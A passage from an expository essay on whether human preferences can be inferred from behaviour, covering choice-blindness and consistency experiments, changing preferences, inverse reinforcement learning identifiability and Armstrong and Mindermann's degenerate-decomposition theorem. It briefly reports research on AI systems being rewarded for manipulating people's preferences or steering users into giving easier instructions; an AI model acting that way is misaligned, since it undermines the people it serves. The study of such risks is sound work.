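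These effects have not replicated well. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) ran similar experiments with everyday goods and with lotteries and found very weak anchoring. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated one of the original experiments, in which people name a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect. A random number probably does not triple what most people will pay for a keyboard. Preference reversals, which many laboratories have reproduced, are now better evidence for constructed preferences than anchoring is.

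Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people's knowledge of their own choices is also unreliable. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice by features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*. In a 2014 experiment, they and their colleagues found that people who saw the same pairs again tended to favour the face they had been misled into thinking they had chosen.

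Someone can have a real preference and still miss a swap a few seconds later, especially when choosing between strangers' faces, where little is at stake. The result matters more for how to check an inferred utility function than for whether preferences exist. Showing people the function and asking whether they accept it is a weak test if they will accept, and give reasons for, the opposite of what they chose.

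### How consistent people are

Other evidence favours stable preferences. In 1969 Tversky reported that some people's choices between gambles were circular, like the stamp collector's preferences. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) reanalysed the evidence and showed that people can make circular choices without ever having circular preferences.

Suppose Alice has three moods, each equally common. In one she ranks café over doughnuts over sandwich, in another doughnuts over sandwich over café, and in the third sandwich over café over doughnuts. Every mood is perfectly consistent. Yet over many days she takes the café over doughnuts two times in three, doughnuts over the sandwich two times in three, and the sandwich over the café two times in three. An observer who looks only at what she usually picks finds a circle. A proper test asks whether any mixture of consistent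 rankings could produce the frequencies. For three options A, B and C, this requires that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For Alice, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. Regenwetter and colleagues found that nearly all the data they examined passed tests of this kind.

Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman (2014) measured consistency in a representative panel of Dutch households rather than among students. Each of 1,182 adults divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at varying prices, knowing that a coin toss would decide which account paid out. Their average score on Afriat's efficiency index was 0.88, which corresponds to wasting about 12 per cent of the money. Each additional standard deviation in the score was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after the researchers allowed for income and education. The score seems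 partly to reflect how well people make decisions in ordinary life.

However, all 25 decisions had the same format. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants would also have looked consistent if an observer had only asked them to state values. A high score is good evidence that a person answers one kind of question consistently, but much weaker evidence that they have a utility function that would predict their answers to other kinds.

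Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people 39 measures of their attitude to risk and retested 109 of them six months later. Some measures were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, and others were questionnaires about how willing people are to take risks or how often they drink or gamble. Scores on the questionnaires correlated reasonably well with one another and were similar six months later, while scores on the behavioural tasks correlated poorly and changed much more. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, mostly from the questionnaires, which had a retest correlation of about 0.85, comparable to that of a personality trait.

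Taken at face value, this reverses the reasoning behind Samuelson's programme, because people's descriptions of themselves are more stable than the choices they make for money in a laboratory. Part of that stability may come from a settled self-image, however, and a questionnaire does not produce a utility function. Knowing that someone is cautious does not tell us how much certain money they would accept in place of a 25 per cent chance of £50.

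### Noise, construction and change

Writers who doubt that people have utility functions often fail to distinguish three claims: that choices are noisy, that people construct preferences when asked for them, and that preferences change over a lifetime. Each claim has different implications for the mapping f(X) = U.

Noise does the least harm. If Alice has one utility function and sometimes slips, there is a right answer, and more observations bring the investigator closer to it as long as the model of her slips is correct. If the model is wrong, more data only makes the investigator more confident in a wrong answer. For example, suppose Alice takes the doughnuts on 27 per cent of her walks. Under the noisily rational model, this means they are worth one unit less to her than the café. But if she takes them on the days when she is in the mood for them, there is no such gap.

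If Alice's choices depend on her mood, f has to return a utility function for each mood and how often each applies. Before an assistant can average these functions, someone has to decide how much Alice's wishes in one mood count against her wishes in another. Each function is unique only up to scale and zero point, so doubling the numbers for one mood would change the average without changing anything about Alice.

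If people construct their preferences when asked, the mapping needs the method of asking, q, as a further input, and becomes f(X, q). The method might be a choice between two bets or a request for a price. For many of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, one method gives a function that ranks the safe bet higher and another gives a function that ranks it lower. Collecting more answers makes each function more precise but does not make the two agree.

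MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable before a first decision and largely fixed after it, so asking a living person one question can affect their answer to the next. With a brain emulation, an investigator could avoid this problem by restarting it from the same state before each question. This would produce a complete record of the answers under each question format, and perhaps an account of how the brain produces each one, but the investigator would still not know which format to trust.

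Some comparisons would come out the same in every column of that table. The students in Ariely and colleagues' study preferred the better wine whatever their social security numbers were, and people prefer £50 to £12 however the question is asked. An investigator could keep only these shared comparisons and return the set of all utility functions consistent with them. This set would not overstate what the choices show, but it would be wide, and it would give the least guidance on options that differ in kind, such as a safe bet and a long shot.

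A person whose preferences change can still have a definite utility function at each moment. The output is then a series U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub>, U<sub>3</sub> and so on, and the hard question is which one an assistant should serve. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert points out that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward for each state and action, while people's preferences drift, sometimes even during a long session of labelling examples for an AI developer.

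*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, models this problem formally. The model replaces the single reward function of an ordinary decision process with a family of them, R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the person's current preferences. The same event can therefore be good under one θ and bad under another. An AI system's actions may affect which θ the person has next.

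Suppose Alice now values the café at 10 and doughnuts at 6, and relentless advertising would change these values to 6 and 12. An assistant that maximises her reward as she will judge it at the time should advertise, since 12 is more than 10. By her present utility function, she would then lose 4 at every lunch. An assistant that always serves her present function would avoid this loss. But it would also keep her away from a cookery course that would teach her to love cooking at home, which she now values at 3 and would come to value at 12.

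Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods can systematically reward a system for influencing people in questionable ways. They also compare eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change. Each either permits influence that seems objectionable or makes the system too cautious to be of much use. Even a perfect record of all of Alice's past and future utility functions wouldn't determine what the system should do, because it doesn't include a ranking of those functions.

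### Whether utility is the wrong format

All of this assumes that a person's values at a given moment fit into a utility function, even if it is hard to find. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue in part that adding up rewards for each state and action works only if the description of the state includes everything that matters about the past. Such rewards therefore cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, though a utility function over whole histories can.

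A deeper objection is that a single number makes all of a person's values commensurable, so that enough of one can always make up for a loss of another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a place with material security but no political freedom. That person may be unable to compare the two, just as others cannot compare the pyramids and the panda. Experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) and by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti (2023) suggest that real people cannot compare some options.

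Their third complaint is that utility leaves out the reasons for a preference. A number can show that Alice prefers the café, but not whether she likes the food, thinks it healthy or objects to eating animals. Those reasons lead to different choices when the café starts serving fish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first *evaluates* the options separately by each relevant concept, such as health or kindness, then *commensurates* the results into a ranking as far as the situation allows, and finally *decides*. The ranking may be incomplete, and the same person may weigh the concepts differently as a parent and as an employee. This model makes it unsurprising that people rank bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them, because they weigh the concepts anew each time.

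A defender of utility functions can concede much of this. Histories can include promises, and a set of utility functions can represent gaps. A function that covered every possible menu would already contain Alice's response to the fish. The investigator needs her reasons to learn that function from a limited number of lunches, which is an objection to relying on a behaviour log more than to using a utility function. Utility functions also have the advantage of being compact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves note that a list of comparisons between possible histories would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. They also accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a particular context, so a local utility function describes them well enough.

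The dispute is then about whether one can combine the local functions into a global one. The obvious way is to let the reward depend on the context as well as the state and sum the rewards, but a system that maximises this sum can increase it by steering people into whichever context gives the most reward, for instance by talking a user into giving it easier instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave some comparisons between contexts permanently unresolved. They cite arguments that an agent with such gaps can still avoid being exploited, as long as it never accepts an offer worse than one it has already turned down.

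This is a good argument against forcing a person's values into one function when nothing about the person determines how to trade them off. It is a weaker argument against utility functions in general, because an assistant that has to spend one budget on both Alice's health and her friendships will trade them off somehow. A set of functions, with an explicit rule for the cases her preferences leave open, at least makes that trade-off visible. The rule would have to come from Alice or whoever builds the assistant, since, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, her preferences do not yet contain it.

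## Inverse reinforcement learning from an optimal demonstrator

Suppose Alice has one stable reward function, knows exactly how the world works, and always takes the best action available to her. A complete record of her behaviour would still not reveal her reward function. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer who sees optimal behaviour can recover the cost function it minimises, and control theorists have studied the question since. AI researchers call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning* because it infers a reward function from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy given a reward function.

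### Which rewards make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. The investigator knows the policy π and the environment, including how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They also know the *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The unknown is R, a list with one reward for each state.

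Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as follows. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R ≥ 0.

Here P<sub>a</sub> is the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, P<sub>π</sub> is the same table when it follows the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R equals R + γP<sub>π</sub>R + γ²P<sub>π</sub>²R + …, which is the reward now, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on. This sum is V, the total value of following the policy from each state. The condition therefore means that P<sub>π</sub>V is at least as large as P<sub>a</sub>V. In every state, the policy leads to next states that are worth at least as much, on average,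 as those any other action leads to.

This condition is easy to check by computer, but it never narrows the candidates to a single reward function. If R is zero everywhere, V is zero too, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for every policy. An agent with this reward has no reason to prefer one behaviour to another, so no observed behaviour can rule the reward out.

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell pick one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. They also suggest penalising large rewards, which tends to give most states zero reward. Nothing about the agent guarantees that the chosen reward is the correct one, since Alice might go to the café every day even if she prefers it only slightly.

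### Liking the café or liking the walk

Excluding the zero reward doesn't solve the problem. Imagine a town with two places, Alice's home and the café, and let γ be 0.9. At each step she either remains where she is or walks to the other place. Here are two reward functions for her:

| Action | Leads to | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at home | Home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the café | Café | 0 | 9 |
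| Stay at the café | Café | 1 | 0 |
| Walk home | Home | 0 | −10 |

Under R, Alice likes being at the café. Staying there forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so walking there from home is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting a step before setting out is worth only 8.1. Going home from the café and coming back is also worth 8.1, less than the 10 she gets by staying. So she should walk to the café and stay there.

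Under R′, she is indifferent to the café, but she loves the walk there and hates the walk back. Setting out at once is worth 9, and waiting one step first is worth 8.1. Once at the café, she gets 0 by staying and −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9 by going home and returning, so her best policy is still to go to the café at once and stay there.

The second function comes from the first by *potential shaping*:

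R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and the *potential* Φ assigns any number we like to each state. In this case Φ is 0 at home and 10 at the café, so the walk to the café gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The added payments cancel over time. Whatever Alice receives for arriving somewhere, she pays back at the next step, after discounting. All that remains is −Φ for the state in which she started, which she can no longer change. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

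That result requires the added rewards to depend on where Alice ends up. Suppose roadworks turn the walk from her home into a loop that ends back at home, and a friend now drives anyone who waits at home to the café. Under R, she should wait, which is worth 9, rather than walk a loop first, which is worth 8.1. But if R′ gives her 9 for the act of walking, every loop earns 9 and walking forever is worth 90. Waiting is worth at most 63.9, so she should walk in circles. If she is at the café, she should leave, because going home is now worth −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71.

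If R′ instead gives her a reward of 9 for *getting* to the café from home, she also receives the 9 when she takes the lift, so waiting is the best choice under R′, as it is under R. Before the roadworks, walking from home always took her to the café, so no record of her behaviour from that time could show whether the reward was for walking or for arriving.

### Learning from how often people do things

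Real people vary their behaviour, and the most widely used methods treat this variation as information. The best-known early example is *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which studied how taxi drivers choose their routes.

They built on an idea of Pieter Abbeel and Ng, who had described behaviour by counting features, such as the miles driven on motorways or the number of left turns. If the reward is a weighted sum of these counts, anyone whose average counts match the driver's also earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But many different mixtures of routes have the same average counts. Ziebart and colleagues pick the mixture with the highest *entropy*, which spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow. In a road network, where each turn has a predictable result, that mixture has the form

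P(route) ∝ exp(θ · feature counts of the route).

The weights θ act as the reward function, and drivers are modelled as noisily rational about whole routes. To find the weights, a computer starts with a guess and calculates how often a driver with those weights would use each kind of road. It then raises the weights of features that real drivers use more often than predicted, lowers the weights of those they use less often, and repeats this until the predicted and real counts match.

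The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. Ziebart and colleagues fitted weights for 22 features to a fifth of the usable trips and used the weights to predict the rest. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. A rival model, which treated drivers as noisily rational in choosing each turn rather than the whole route, reached 77.3 per cent.

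The same behaviour can imply different preferences depending on which of the two kinds of noise the observer assumes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road and split later. With noise in the choice between whole routes, drivers take each route a third of the time. With noise in the choice at each junction, half of them take the separate road and a quarter take each of the others. An observer who saw the second pattern but assumed noise between whole routes would conclude that drivers prefer the separate road.

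Later versions use *maximum causal entropy*, in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far. This matters when actions have random results, because a driver can't choose a road based on an accident that hasn't happened yet. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation in the field.

The taxi study shows that an inferred reward function can predict behaviour well. It is weaker evidence about what any of the 25 drivers wants, since the model gave them all the same weights and Ziebart and colleagues judged it only by its predictions on the same roads.

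### One free number for each state

A noisily rational agent with zero reward would choose every action equally often, so any other pattern of choices rules out the zero reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this to reject the impression that rewards can never be identified. But noise doesn't remove all of the ambiguity.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains. Their agent is noisily rational about the total value of each action, including its later consequences. If π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, every reward function that fits has the form

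f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that a leads to).

Here λ measures the noise and is the inverse of α in the earlier formula. The function v gives the total value of being in each state. The investigator can observe π but not v, and Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of v, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k unknown values. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy has only n × (k − 1) independent values, and n values of the reward function can be chosen freely. In Alice's town there are four rewards to find and only two independent frequencies. Any two solutions differ by potential shaping, with the payments calculated for the current environment, so a noisily rational Alice would also behave identically under R and R′.

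An investigator could even set v to zero everywhere, which gives f = λ log π. If Alice walks to the café from home 90 per cent of the time and λ is 1, the walk is worth −0.11 and waiting is worth −2.30. On this account, she cares only about the actions themselves and walks because she likes walking. This utility function is hardly more informative than Shah's, which awards a point for every action the policy prescribes.

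Economists reached a similar result in work on *dynamic discrete choice*. John Rust had studied a manager who decided each month whether to replace the engines of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. In 1994 he showed that such choices don't determine the decision-maker's utilities, even if the economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that the utilities become identifiable once the economist also fixes the utility of one action in every state. This fixes n numbers, one for each state, which is as many as Cao and colleagues found to be free.

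Fixing those numbers by convention can lead to mistakes. An economist might assume that Alice gets a utility of 0 from staying where she is, both at home and at the café. If her true reward function is R, this assumption produces R′, which would predict her behaviour perfectly until the roadworks and then wrongly predict that she walks in circles.

### Watching the same person in several environments

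One solution is to observe Alice both before and after the roadworks. Cao and colleagues proved that observing a noisily rational agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward function up to a constant. The town before the roadworks and the town after them are different enough. Shaping could fit Alice's behaviour in both only if it assigned the same potential to home and the café, and it would then change every reward by the same amount.

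Two different discount factors would also be enough, as long as the reward function stayed the same. That is harder to arrange, since it requires someone whose patience changes while their other preferences stay the same.

Amin and Singh study perfectly rational agents whose rewards depend only on the state. They separate two kinds of ambiguity about those rewards. *Representational* ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, comes from the choice of zero point and units, and from the fact that a constant reward fits any behaviour. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the agent never had to make the relevant choice in the observed environment.

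Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the same path is also rewarding, but less so. If the experimenter builds walls that make x far away and y close, the agent's choice can reveal y's value. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and y is 4 steps away. If the agent goes to y and stays there when x is 11 steps away, but goes to x when x is 10 steps away, then y must be worth between 0.9<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.48 and 0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.53 times as much as x.

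If the experimenter can create any environment, Amin and Singh can find the rewards to any desired accuracy. They first find the best state through a knockout tournament, in which the agent shows which state of each pair it would rather be in forever, and then find the worst through a second tournament. They value each remaining state by comparing it with gambles between the best and the worst, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern method, but the experimenter changes what the agent's actions do instead of asking it about lotteries. One experiment can test every state at once, so about twenty experiments are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of one hundredth.

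An experimenter who can only build walls has less power. Amin and Singh simulated this with mazes of 100 squares, in which one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. Even the best of 100 random mazes, used alone with a rule like Ng and Russell's, left an error of more than 5 in some square's reward. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible worked much better, and they proved that this strategy needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

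### What different kinds of data leave open

Joar Skalse and colleagues (2023) examined several kinds of data that a person might provide and asked what would remain ambiguous with an unlimited supply of each. One kind is comparisons between whole paths, similar to the judgements that developers collect to train language models. Combining such results with those above gives the following picture, assuming that the investigator knows how noisy the person is:

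| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy in one environment | Every reward that makes the policy optimal, including zero |
| Noisily rational policy in one environment | One number for each state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting points, and rewards for steps that never occur |
| Noisily rational policies in two sufficiently different environments | A constant |
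| Optimal policies in any environment the experimenter wants, with rewards that depend only on the state | Scale and zero point |

How much an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. R and R′ predict Alice's behaviour in the unchanged town equally well. An assistant advising her after the roadworks has to know whether she gets her reward from walking or from arriving, but it can ignore shaping that depends on where she ends up. Shaping can also matter if her discount factor changes, because the shaping rewards cancel only for the γ used to calculate them. Someone who wants to compensate Alice for an hour's closure of the café needs to know whether being there is worth 1 to her or nothing.

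Asking Alice to compare single steps could settle that last question. R assigns 0 to both a step of waiting at home and the walk to the café, whereas R′ assigns 0 to the wait and 9 to the walk. But Alice would have to judge the walk without considering the lunch that follows, and an investigator can't easily tell whether she did.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator knows what is good for her. But someone who has just joined a film service might watch a bit of everything before realising that they like thrillers best, so their early choices reveal little about their taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a *predictor* can infer from watching such a *learner*. The learner sees the reward of each action it takes, while the predictor sees only the actions.

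The first assumption is only that the learner has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that the average reward it misses per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then identify a good action by assuming that the learner's most recent action is best. With a single repeated choice and rewards between 0 and 1, someone who follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. With several states, the predictor applies the rule separately in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

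Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the predictor can't be sure of learning anything more. A viewer who picks a thriller every evening has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy all films equally. No method can distinguish these cases, so in at least one of them the predictor's total error grows in proportion to the number of evenings. The same holds if the predictor only has to estimate how often a noisily rational person with these tastes would choose each film.

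Their other learner is noisily rational about its current estimates of the rewards, which become accurate over time. The predictor can count how often the learner has taken each action and convert the frequencies into rewards with a logarithm. For example, a viewer with α = 1 who has picked thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent values thrillers about log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 more than comedies. Early mistakes distort the counts less as choices accumulate. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the predictor's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average error tends towards zero.

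This guarantee starts only once the learner has tried every action, which could take a very long time in a large film library. It also relies on the learner continuing to choose bad films at a predictable rate, because those choices reveal how bad the films are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. They conjecture that good guarantees also exist for this learner on the two weaker goals of predicting its choice frequencies and finding its best action.

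When there are several states, the positive result concerns the total value of each action, including its later consequences. It also assumes that the predictor knows the sum of these values in each state. That assumption supplies one number per state, which Cao and colleagues showed cannot be inferred from a policy. The predictor therefore learns how much better one action is than another in each state, but still cannot tell R from R′.

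### Inferring beliefs from a known utility function

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator knows how the environment works and then solve for the reward. One can instead assume the utility function and solve for the demonstrator's beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem of this kind by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt.

A doctor who wants only to cure the patient has to choose between two treatments. Treatment A can work only if the patient has a certain gene, and treatment B only if the patient lacks it. An experimenter varies the probability α that the patient has the gene and tells the doctor each value. If the doctor switches from B to A at α = 0.6, the two treatments must seem equally good there, so 0.6 × (A's success rate with the gene) = 0.4 × (B's success rate without it). The doctor therefore believes that A's success rate is two thirds of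 B's.

Richens and Everitt repeat this method with many changes to the environment. If the agent responds optimally to all of them, its choices reveal the complete causal structure of the part of the world that affects its utility, except in rare cases such as exact ties. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the recovered model contains errors that grow only in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem covers decisions that affect the agent's utility without changing the environment that determines it. In a follow-up with David Abel, they show that an agent's policy also reveals how the environment responds to actions if the agent can pursue a large enough range of multi-step goals.

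As Levine notes, the theorem does not show that the agent represents this model internally. The theorem also requires us to know the utility function, just as inverse reinforcement learning requires us to know the agent's beliefs. We can't infer both from behaviour alone, as Thoma's example of the boat illustrates.

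## A complete record of an irrational person's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the assumption that the demonstrator chooses well or errs in a known way. Christiano's easy goal inference problem drops this assumption and makes everything else as favourable as possible. The investigator has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of a person's complete policy, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Further experiments on the person's behaviour could not help, because the table already contains their results.

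Perfect prediction would only let a machine imitate Alice, so Christiano regards the model of her mistakes as the main problem. He doubts that the usual machine learning methods could produce this model, because developers judge models by predictive accuracy, and two models can make identical predictions about Alice but differ in which of her actions they classify as mistakes. Writing the model by hand may be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour, because human decision-making evolved as many interacting processes and it isn't clear what a person without flaws would do. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, Christiano's best guess is something like reproductive success, which is no use to anyone who wants to help Alice.

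### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this doubt as a theorem. They assume the investigator knows Alice's policy and her environment completely, and they count any function from reward functions to policies as a planner.

*Theorem 1.* For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

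The record of Alice's behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function. It rules out only planners that never produce π, whatever the reward function. Watching her in more environments would remove most of the ambiguity if she were rational, but it doesn't help when she may be irrational, because a planner that ignores its reward function can reproduce whatever she does in those environments too.

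A Bayesian investigator would judge each reward function by how probable it makes the observed behaviour:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is undefined without P(p), a prior probability for each planner, and the record doesn't supply one. Treating all planners as equally likely is no way out. In a town with two places and two actions there are four possible policies, and for any reward function on a finite list of candidates, exactly a quarter of all planners turn it into Alice's policy. Every candidate therefore gives her behaviour a probability of one quarter, and the investigator finishes with the same opinion about her wishes as before. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

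Armstrong illustrates the problem with a machine that presses button A until an observer presses button X, then presses button B until the observer presses X again. We could interpret the machine as wanting to press A, in which case X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It might instead want to press B, in which case X frees it from a constraint. Or it could be fully rational throughout, with X changing what it wants. Even if such a simple machine doesn't want anything, the same three interpretations are available for someone who changes their habits after therapy or a long advertising campaign, and we would want to know which is correct.

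### Helping someone whose wishes are unknown

An assistant that knows nothing about Alice's reward function might still look for a cautious policy that does reasonably well whatever she wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, shows a limit on how well this can work. It studies an agent whose reward signal may be distorted in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to an assistant that observes Alice's wishes only through her behaviour, where her planner may distort those wishes in any way.

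The *regret* of a policy π under R is the difference between what the best policy would earn and what π earns. For every policy π that the assistant could follow,

max<sub>R</sub> Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max<sub>π′, R</sub> Reg(π′, R).

In words, some reward function makes the assistant's policy at least half as bad as the worst thing it could possibly have done.

The proof compares the assistant's regret under a reward function R with its regret under the negative, −R. R is the function with the widest gap between the best policy, which earns M, and the worst, which earns m, so the largest possible regret is M − m. If the assistant's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R all totals change sign, so the best policy earns −m, the assistant's policy earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is half of that or more.

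The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem and an example with two states. Only one state is rewarding, and the assistant doesn't know which. In the worst case, it can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state is rewarding.

This bound concerns the worst case over all reward functions, including ones nobody would attribute to a human. An assistant that can rule out even a few of them may do much better. Everitt and colleagues take their theorem as a reason to specify how the observed reward relates to the true one.

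### Five accounts of the same behaviour

Theorems like these usually matter little once we prefer simpler hypotheses. Any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but 10 fits the simplest rule. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not solve the problem for irrational agents.

In the earlier example of the town with two places, Alice can stay where she is or walk to the other place. She always walks to the café and stays there. Suppose the sensible explanation is that she wants to write a novel, which she can only do at home, but gives in to temptation. The table shows this explanation and four others, with the reward each assigns to every action.

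| Account | Stay at home | Walk to the café | Stay at the café | Walk home | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gives in to temptation |
| Sign-flipped | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Treats any reward as the tempted planner would treat its negative |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows Alice's policy whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
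| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The last three are Armstrong and Mindermann's *degenerate decompositions*. On the indifferent account, Alice has no wishes and her planner encodes all of her behaviour. On the greedy account, her reward function encodes all of it, since she gets 1 for doing what her policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. This is Shah's construction with a planner added. The anti-greedy account reverses both the reward and the planner, so Alice takes the action with the lowest reward at every step.

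The sign-flipped account applies the same reversal to the sensible account. For any planner p, define −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. In this account, Alice hates writing at home, and a planner that gets things systematically backwards takes her to the café.

An assistant that accepted the sensible account would help Alice stay at home, and one that accepted the sign-flipped account would try to stop her from ever staying there. On the indifferent account, nothing the assistant does matters to her, and on the greedy account, her behaviour is already perfect. On the anti-greedy account, she should do the opposite of whatever she does. In this town, that would keep her at home with her novel, but in the rest of her life it would also make her step in front of cars she now avoids.

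### What each account costs

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the pair's Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs both.

First, if a pair (p, R) fits, applying p to R gives the policy. That takes one short instruction, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

Second, anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a short program. For the indifferent pair, the program ignores its input, returns π and attaches a reward function of zero. For the greedy pair, it returns 1 if an action is the one that π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and attaches a loop that picks the action with the highest number. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs. It follows that

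K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c,

where c is the length of these extra instructions. It doesn't depend on how complicated Alice is.

Similarly, reversing both signs of any pair takes only a short instruction, and the same instruction restores the original. The complexities of the two pairs therefore differ by at most c. So if the sensible account of Alice is simple, the account in which she wants the exact opposite is simple too.

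All of this depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes billions of digits. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if the constructions above never add more than c to the complexity of a pair, and "reasonable" if it is c-reasonable for a c that seems intuitively low enough. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

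| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy | Proved |
| An assistant that can exclude no reward function risks at least half the maximum regret | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits | Proved for reasonable languages |
| Reversing both signs barely changes a pair's complexity | Proved for reasonable languages |
| The sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest pair that fits | Conjectured |

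One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS draft objected that the constant in their proofs could be large and asked for an upper bound. The final version has a cleaner argument but still gives no number. The same reviewer saw little novelty in the regret bound, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it, and recommended emphasising simplicity more.

The size of c matters because the standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. A pair that needs 20 extra bits gets about a millionth of the weight. If the sensible pair were the simplest one that fits, even a modest c would make the degenerate pairs very improbable. The sign-flipped pair's weight would be closer to the sensible pair's, since minus signs take few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann need their conjecture to show that Occam's razor leads to a degenerate pair.

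### Whether the sensible account is too complex

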